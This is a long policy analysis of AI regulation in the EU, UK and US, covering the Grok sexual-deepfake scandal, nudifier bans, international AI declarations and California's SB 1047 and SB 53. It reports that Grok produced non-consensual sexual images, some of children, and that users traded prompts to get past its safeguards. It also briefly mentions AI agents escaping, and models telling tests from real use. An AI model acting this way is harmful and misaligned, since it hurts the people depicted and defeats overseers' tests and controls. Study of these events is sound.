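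The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of which showed children. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports another count of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Both figures are estimates based on a broader definition of "sexualised" than the one in most criminal laws, but even the lower figure amounts to about 200,000 images a day.

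The company tightened Grok's limits in stages. It first restricted image generation to paying users, which the state of Virginia later argued "simply made that generation profitable". Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026) reported that on 14 January the company announced limits on image editing for all users. CalMatters (2026) describes part of the change as a block that applied only in places where generating pictures of people in bikinis is illegal.

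These measures did not fully work. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people after users said the subjects did not consent. In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes still on Grok's website, including some of an American politician, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

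Musk's companies blame the users. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a November statement in which they said that offenders had deliberately bypassed Grok's safeguards and that the company had "acted promptly" to tighten them. In July xAI had sued one user it accused of making child abuse material. The defence has some merit, since some users did trade prompts for getting past the limits, but it does not explain the first weeks, when plain requests were enough.

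### Ofcom, the Commission and the American states

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation into the platform a week later. In February it said it could not investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images, though it was considering a case over that service's age checks for pornography. The Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation into X and xAI. That investigation can cover how the images were made because it concerns the use of personal data.

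In February and March, Ofcom's researchers also tested X and Grok using their own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom found that some users who had not proved their age could still see pornography on X. X fixed this, and on 14 October Ofcom dropped the child-protection part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom said the flaw was not directly related to the reports that had prompted the investigation. After nine months, the fix was the investigation's clearest result, and Ofcom had made no finding on the Grok images.

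The European Commission opened its case on 26 January, according to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before doing so. According to an account republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an official told reporters that X's first corrective measures had not convinced the Commission.

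Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, examined the three yearly risk reports that X had produced. None assessed Grok as a risk. In one, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on the platform as low-risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. If the Commission agrees, the omission of Grok would itself count against X. If it does not, a platform could add a risky AI tool and leave it out of its risk reports.

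The Commission's case was still open in early December. That is not unusually slow, because its only completed case against X took two years. That case ended in December 2025 with a €120 million fine, partly because X's blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts to trust.

In the US, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI in January and within days sent the company a letter ordering it to stop creating and distributing the images. The letter relied on laws against child abuse material, deepfake pornography and unfair business practices, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued X, its parent company SpaceX, and xAI, which is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

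In both lawsuits, the states use consumer protection law to accuse the companies of removing standard safeguards to attract users and of misleading the public about the safeguards that remained. They probably chose this law because Section 230 immunity is less likely to block a claim about a company's own design choices and advertising than one about what its users posted. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, and The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the states also want the companies to hand over illegal profits. No court has ruled on the claims.

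The Take It Down Act was of limited use because its 48-hour removal rule took effect four months after the peak in sexualised Grok images. The Act also covers only nudity and sexual conduct, so a woman whom Grok had depicted in a bikini could not use it to demand removal. In May the FTC reminded X and more than a dozen other platforms of the new duty, according to Fox LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026).

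| Authority | Legal question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Did X protect users from illegal content? | Open, no finding |
| UK Information Commissioner | Did X and xAI use personal data lawfully? | No outcome announced |
| European Commission | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok? | Open, no finding |
| California | Did xAI break state law on sexual images? | Stop order sent in January |
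| Oregon and Virginia | Did the companies mislead and harm consumers? | In court since 23 November |

Eleven months after the images appeared, no regulator in the EU, the UK or the US had fined X or xAI over them. The company had changed Grok within about two weeks of the outcry, under pressure from bad publicity, new investigations and temporary bans in Malaysia and Indonesia.

### Bans on "nudifier" tools

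Grok, a general chatbot, could make images of people undressed, and services known as nudifiers exist for that purpose. The AI Act's new ban, in force since 2 December 2026, applies to both. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes the ban as covering AI-generated child abuse material and realistic sexual images, audio and video of identifiable people who have not consented. A company may not sell a tool made to produce such material, or a general generator without reasonable safeguards against it. People also may not use an AI system to make such material in the course of their work.

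The clause on safeguards matters most for Grok. Under the DSA, the Commission has to assess whether a platform managed its risks well enough. Under the ban, authorities can act against the company that provides the generator and impose the AI Act's highest fines, even if the generator is a standalone app that shares nothing with other users. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had yet to enforce its existing ones. That doubt is reasonable for X, but the DSA would not have covered a small nudifier app that sends each picture to a single customer.

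Britain has so far concentrated on the people who make intimate images without consent. Sharing such an image was already a crime, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been a crime to create one or ask for one to be created. In December 2025 the government announced a plan to outlaw nudifier tools as well. Ofcom is pressing platforms to stop the images from spreading, and in September it warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place (Ofcom, 2026).

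The US has no federal ban on nudification tools. The FTC wrote to 12 companies that offer them, but its objection was that the companies gave victims no way to request removal. A company that added a working complaints form would apparently satisfy that part of the law and could keep offering its tool.

Minnesota went further and banned the technology, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The law took effect on 1 August 2026. xAI has challenged it as a violation of free speech, and a federal appeals court has temporarily blocked it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

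### Safety or censorship?

European officials describe their platform laws as safety rules, much like those for cars or food. In its launch statement on the Grok case, reproduced in nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*, Ofcom said that "Ofcom is not a censor" and that it does not tell platforms which posts to remove. It judges whether a company's systems are adequate. The DSA works in a similar way and includes some protection for speech. A platform that removes a post must normally give its reasons and let the user appeal, and large platforms must assess risks to freedom of expression along with other risks.

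The Trump administration calls these laws censorship, and has backed that view with trade threats and visa bans. Shortly before the Commission fined X, Vice President JD Vance said that the EU was punishing the company for refusing to censor. In a July 2025 report, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued that a regulator can suppress speech without ordering any removals, because a platform that risks losing 6 per cent of its turnover will delete lawful posts when in doubt. They also argued that large platforms prefer one set of rules for the whole world, so European law can determine what Americans may say to each other.

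The argument about incentives is serious because platforms face much larger penalties for leaving up too much content than for taking down too much. The DSA's term "systemic risk" is also vague, and it covers effects on elections and public debate, where an official's idea of harm may be partisan.

The administration has chosen a poor case to make the point, however, because X's €120 million fine had nothing to do with removing posts. On 24 September the US Justice Department applied to support X's attempt to have the fine annulled (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The Commission replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make such laws. In July it had already accepted X's proposed remedies for some of the breaches, calling them an important step in the right direction (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*,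 2026).

The dispute over hate speech is much more real. British law makes it a crime to stir up racial hatred, whereas the US Constitution protects most hateful speech. In May 2026 X promised Ofcom that it would review British users' reports of suspected hate and terrorist content faster. It has met the agreed targets for speed, but in October Ofcom was still worried about how well X removes illegal material. An American regulator could not lawfully demand most of this, and someone who agrees with the American rule will see the British one as censorship, however careful Ofcom's procedures are.

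Free-speech groups do not always side with the administration. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposed the Take It Down Act because a platform with 48 hours to decide may delete whatever anyone complains about, including satire and journalism. Critics could cite Trump's statement to Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (Masnick, 2026) raises the same concern. It condemns nudifier apps and Grok but calls Minnesota's ban far too broad and probably unconstitutional.

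### Agreement on intimate images

Child sexual abuse material is illegal in the EU, the UK and the US, and AI has not changed that. X calls such material "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated, and says that people who try to make it should be prosecuted. The three have moved closer together on intimate images of adults since 2025. All now treat publishing a realistic fake nude of a real person without consent as a wrong, and expect platforms to remove such images once they know of them. The US has the most exact deadline for removal, under a law that Trump signed and his administration enforces.

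The EU, the UK and the US agree most closely on removing sexual images of real people and children and punishing those who publish them. They agree less on prevention, because only the EU has a ban in force across its whole territory that requires developers of image generators to build in safeguards. There is little sign that the three are moving towards common rules on what other content platforms should remove.

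## International declarations and treaties

The EU, the UK and the US have also signed several texts on AI together. All but one are political declarations, which no court enforces and which a government can ignore with no penalty beyond some embarrassment. The exception is a treaty that all three signed in 2024 and only the EU has ratified.

| Text | Date | Legally binding? | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
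| EU-US roadmap on trustworthy AI | December 2022 | No | Yes | Not involved | Yes |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | Yes, once in force | Signed and ratified | Signed | Signed |
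| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | No | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | No | Commission president signed | No | No |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | No | No, though three member states did | Yes | No |

### The first texts, 2022 and 2023

The EU and the US began by working on shared definitions. In December 2022 their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for senior officials from both sides, published a joint roadmap on AI risk. It promised these definitions and, as PLC Magazine notes, closer cooperation in the bodies that write international standards. Officials published the first 65 definitions in May 2023. They help specialists understand each other, but neither side had to put them into law.

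In October 2023 the G7 countries and the EU adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct, which is voluntary. It lists eleven kinds of action for developers of advanced AI, such as testing for risks before release, reporting a model's limits publicly, protecting its weights and labelling AI-generated content. Much of this closely resembles the promises that President Biden had obtained from American companies three months earlier. Since February 2025 developers have also been able to publish reports on their compliance through the OECD. The reports make companies easier to compare, but the OECD doesn't verify them.

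Two days after the G7 published its code, 28 countries, including China, and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. The declaration committed governments to study the risks together and to develop risk-based policies, but acknowledged that those policies could differ between countries. A government with no AI statute could therefore sign it as easily as the EU could.

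### What governments and companies promised in Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which supported cooperation between testing institutes. Ministers from a larger group of countries agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks, in time for the next summit in Paris. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds.

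The companies' promises were more specific. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before training them
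2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
3. explain how it would keep the risks below those thresholds
4. refuse to develop or release a model if no safeguards could do so
5. publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit

The fourth promise is stricter than anything in the American state laws, but each company chooses its own thresholds. By the end of 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Some of these companies had published late.

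Nobody can enforce the commitments. In August 2025, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing detailed information about its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its promises. The dispute went unresolved because no British authority had the power to decide who was right.

### A shared account of the evidence

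The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which may have lasted better than the declaration. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about a hundred experts contribute, and some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers. Britain's AISI provides the secretariat. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

The International AI Safety Report summarises what researchers know about general-purpose AI's abilities and risks, and how well safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can still use it. It helps most with technical questions. For example, the 2026 edition found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which matters to anyone who relies on test results. Officials in Brussels and London can both start from this evidence instead of commissioning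 their own studies.

A government needs more than evidence to decide how much risk to accept. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may impose useless rules, while one that waits for proof may act too late. The EU has mostly chosen to act early, while the UK has mostly chosen to wait.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, confirmed that the US had declined to back the 2026 edition after supporting the first. The UN has also set up its own scientific panel on AI. When the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the US and Paraguay voted against.

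### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, including the UK, and is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and Eunews (2024) lists the UK, the US and the EU among the first ten signatories. The Council of Europe (2026) calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

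The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each country that joins must make sure its use of AI respects principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. It must have a process for assessing and reducing risks, offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system violates, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention has no compute threshold and no list of dangerous capabilities. It focuses much more on AI safety in the broad sense than on biological weapons or loss of control.

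The convention's rules apply in full to public authorities, such as a British police force using facial recognition, and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each country can either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. The second option was a compromise after the US pressed for room to leave private companies out. Countries cannot ignore private companies, but they have a great deal of freedom over how to address the risks.

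The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that countries have chosen different ways to cover private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will use the AI Act, which it had already passed, so joining the treaty required no new statute for companies. Neither Britain nor the US has made a declaration, and both can wait until they ratify to choose.

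There are three exemptions:

- national defence falls outside the convention completely
- a country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law
- research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law

The last exemption could matter for escaped agents. A model that breaks into a hospital's records during a test might well interfere with patients' privacy, in which case the convention would apply. The convention would be harder to apply to an agent that only uses someone's spare computing power.

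The convention is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month waiting period. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. The treaty database lists 21 signatories and no other ratification. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three member states must still ratify. If four countries, including three members, ratified this month, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

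A Council of Europe leaflet lists "all G7 members" among the signatories. That is true only if the EU's signature covers France, Germany and Italy, which have not signed separately.

British ministers have avoided saying when the UK will ratify the convention. In the House of Lords on 23 June 2026, Lord Clement-Jones asked for a date and reminded the government of its statement that ratification would "enhance" existing laws. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the convention "does not create new human rights obligations" and lets countries rely on sector regulators, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If she is right, Britain could ratify with little change to its law, which makes the delay harder to explain. But the convention requires remedies and transparency, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026)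 lists the lack of both among the problems with existing British protections. Ministers may have to either change the law or argue that it already meets these requirements.

The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, but the Trump administration has not ratified it. Even if the EU, the UK and the US all ratified it, the convention would bind them only loosely, because it has no court and no fines. Countries report their actions to a conference of the parties, which can discuss problems and make recommendations.

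### Why Britain and the US refused to sign in Paris

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The EU and about 60 countries, including China, signed its final statement. The statement called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable, and covered jobs and energy use as well as risk. It imposed no specific duties on developers.

The British government said it agreed with much of the text but objected that it did not provide enough "practical clarity" on global governance or deal adequately with harder questions of national security. A spokesman denied that Britain was following the US, and the government signed separate agreements in Paris on cybersecurity and sustainability.

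The security objection is consistent with ministers' decision to rename the AI Safety Institute three days later. The other objection is less convincing. Britain had already written the Bletchley Declaration, which was hardly more practical, and a year later it signed the New Delhi declaration, which also contains no concrete commitments. A wish to avoid isolating the new American administration probably played some part, despite what the spokesman said.

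The US gave no detailed public explanation for refusing the text, so Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit is the best guide. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that the US intended to keep its lead and wanted other countries to use American technology, and that excessive regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off. He also said AI should be free from ideological bias, never become a tool of censorship, and create jobs for American workers instead of replacing them. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act and data protection law by name, and warned governments against tightening their rules on American companies.

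Vance argued that when a large, established company asks for regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the company. Lawyers and auditors take up a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's, so a rule that looks neutral can keep out competitors. This is a problem with broad rules, including some of the EU's high-risk requirements, but it is a weaker objection to the frontier rules, whose heaviest duties fall on only a few developers.

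He also argued that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. His administration partly abandoned that position in 2026, when officials considered compulsory checks on new models.

Britain and the US therefore refused the same text for nearly opposite reasons. British officials wanted more about security, and Vance wanted less regulation.

### New Delhi and the autumn of 2026

At the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, the EU, the UK and the US once again all signed a declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. Most of the text was about wider access to AI, economic growth, skills and science, and its section on secure and trusted AI relied on voluntary action. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a UK Parliament committee that the central question at the summit was how to combine adoption and innovation with trust, security and safety.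 The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, rejected "global governance of AI" at the summit, but could sign the declaration because it didn't create any.

After AI agents escaped that summer, some governments asked for much more. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and bring countries together when models reach certain capabilities. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, compares this to a proposal from Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government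 publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the US, the UK, China, France, Japan and India had not signed.

President Emmanuel Macron then gathered leaders and AI companies for the Paris Call on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and says the text remains open to others. An updated list in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine countries, now including the UK and Japan. France, Finland and the Netherlands signed, but the EU as a body did not. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting but did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

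Signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format and to build rapid alert systems for serious incidents. Developers including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This promise therefore covers unreleased models, which the AI Act may not. But developers need to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The French group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak to be effective.

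Those softer terms may explain why Britain signed the Paris Call but not the September text. Britain has no law on frontier models, so it would find it awkward to demand that other countries make testing mandatory.

### Proposals for a global agreement

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN's record is a reason to be cautious about this timetable. Its Global Digital Compact of 2024 contains principles on AI, but Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches* notes that UN processes have aimed at dialogue and shared principles, not binding rules.

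Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US, China and the EU, in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- people can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
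- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He also credited President Trump with the word "guardrails", probably to win him over. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

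MPs had been pressing for action at home and abroad. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI safety and governance in October, starting with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to inspect models, require incident reports or stop a dangerous model. It also called Britain's chance to lead internationally, with the G20 presidency approaching, a "window of opportunity".

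The UK government has chosen to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This makes some sense because British rules alone would have limited influence over companies based in California, but it could delay British legislation indefinitely. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that the plan needs both the US and China, so if either refused, Britain could be left without an international agreement or an AI law of its own.

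The Trump administration prefers promises from companies, such as the White House accord, and direct talks with China. In September, Axios reported, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Unlike a European declaration, these talks include the only other country with comparable models, but they leave out the EU and the UK.

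### Did the declarations change any domestic rule?

Among the international agreements, the Seoul company commitments have the strongest claim to have influenced regulation. The AI Act requires the AI Office to take account of "international approaches" when it helps to draw up codes of practice, and the EU's Code includes a rule much like the companies' fourth commitment. The commitments also led companies that had no safety framework to write one, which made it easier for California to require frameworks by law. Their influence is uncertain, however, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit.

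The influence of the other texts is much harder to find. EU negotiators had agreed the substance of the AI Act before the Seoul summit and before anyone signed the Council of Europe's convention. The Bletchley summit helped create important testing institutes but gave them no powers over companies. In January 2026, a speaker in the House of Lords complained that ministers had "stalled" on the binding rules they had promised, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026).

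Signing an international declaration does little to protect a country's own AI safety rules, as the US shows most clearly. It had endorsed the Hiroshima code, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Declaration by the time Trump revoked the reporting duty Biden had imposed, in January 2025. None of these obliged Trump to keep the duty, or even to explain how he would pursue the same aims without it.

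By joining the Paris Call, the UK accepted that developers should meet rigorous safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, but no UK authority has the power to oversee them.

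## Political obstacles in the United States

None of the declarations that American officials signed required Congress to legislate, and Congress has still passed no statute on frontier models. The main arguments about such a law developed in California in 2024, during the fight over a state bill, SB 1047.

### The fight over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Their developers would have had to:

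- write a safety plan before training, and follow it
- keep the ability to shut the model down completely
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents within 72 hours

The AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have let California's attorney general sue a developer whose model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

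The shutdown duty alarmed developers of open-weight models, who cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. Legislators eventually limited the duty to models under the developer's control. The original developer would still have had some responsibility for modified copies, but if a modification cost more than $10 million, whoever made it would have taken over the duties.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did some Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and campaign groups such as Economic Security California Action, which published *Veto of Popular AI Safety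 Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Supporters of SB 1047 thought it required little of developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, wrote that its safeguards mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it. This describes the safety plan fairly but understates the bill's other requirements, since a developer that followed its plan perfectly could still have had to withhold its model.

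California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's size threshold and said that it ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that the state had a role in national security, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

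Newsom's point about use is a good one for hiring software but weak for catastrophic risk, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails. If small models are dangerous too, that is a reason to add them to the bill. He also mentioned in his message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the industry's warnings about innovation may have influenced him more than his stated reasons suggest.

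### How SB 53 passed

Newsom commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, which was published in June 2025. According to CSIS, it recommended transparency as a way to advance safety research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, found that the controversy over SB 1047 had already led several states to write bills that dealt more with disclosure and less with liability. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the requirements for a safety plan and incident reports but dropped most of what companies had opposed.

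| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Required | Required of large developers |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Optional |
| Duties for owners of large computing clusters | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation that caused harm | $1 million per violation |

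Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation depended on the cost of the training run. For the smallest run the bill covered, which cost $100 million, the maximum was about $10 million, ten times that under SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### A moratorium loses by 99 votes to 1

While California was rewriting its bill, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending package. Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most others need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

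Under the Senate's Byrd rule, however, a budget bill may contain only provisions that really concern the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to comply with it only if they wanted funds from a federal broadband programme, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explained.

Many Republicans disliked the proposed moratorium on state AI laws as much as Democrats did. Republican governors objected to losing power over their states, and 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that it would block laws protecting children online and musicians whose voices AI could copy. She negotiated a five-year version with exceptions, then abandoned it and proposed removing the moratorium from the bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

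Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the Senate's vote to remove it suggests. Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, voted for removal once he had clearly lost. Many senators still wanted preemption, but would not ban state laws without a federal law to replace them. Another attempt at preemption, through the annual defence bill, failed that December.

### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025 President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. He threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. He also asked the federal communications and consumer protection agencies to look for ways to override state rules, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law.

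An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal rule, and Congress has passed hardly any rules on AI. One argument the order suggests is that state laws unlawfully regulate commerce between states. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The threat to funding can also be challenged, because Congress sets the conditions of federal grants.

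On 20 March 2026 the White House published its recommendations for a federal AI law. According to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, the recommendations covered child safety, copyright, protection from liability and the preemption of state laws, and the administration wanted Congress to act by the end of the year. Congress had not acted by early December.

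The Justice Department has backed xAI's court challenges to two state laws. In April 2026 it joined the company's lawsuit over Colorado's original AI Act. In August it filed a statement supporting xAI against Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported on a federal proposal in July that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

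The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to repeal or narrow their AI legislation. It probably overstates the order's effect in Colorado, where legislators had already postponed their act in August 2025, before the order. Illinois still enacted its frontier law almost seven months after the order.

### The First Amendment

State and federal AI laws also have to withstand free-speech challenges. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them, and laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to publish information.

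In 2022 California passed AB 587, which required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content. X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that requiring these reports probably violated the First Amendment. The government can usually make a company disclose plain facts about its product, such as the ingredients of a food, but the judges reasoned that deciding what counts as hate speech means taking a position on a political controversy. They therefore applied the strictest test, which required the state to show that it had a compelling aim and had pursued it narrowly. The law failed, and in February 2025 the state agreed not to enforce these reporting requirements.

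SB 53 is easier to defend, because a statement that a company tested whether its model could help with biological weapons is much closer to a list of ingredients. A company could still argue that estimating the risk of losing control of a model means taking sides in a dispute among experts. An American copy of the EU's rule on large-scale manipulation would be harder to defend, because it would make developers tell the government how their models might affect public opinion, which is close to what the court rejected. That may be one reason to expect American frontier laws to cover only weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

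### The case for one rule, and for fifty

State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman, warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" could cause America to fall behind China (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*).

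Differing rules add to small companies' legal costs. A start-up that sells hiring software across the country may need lawyers to compare definitions, notices and audit rules in a dozen places. There is also a democratic objection that if a developer follows California's rules everywhere, Californian legislators have in effect made a decision for people in Ohio, who cannot vote for them.

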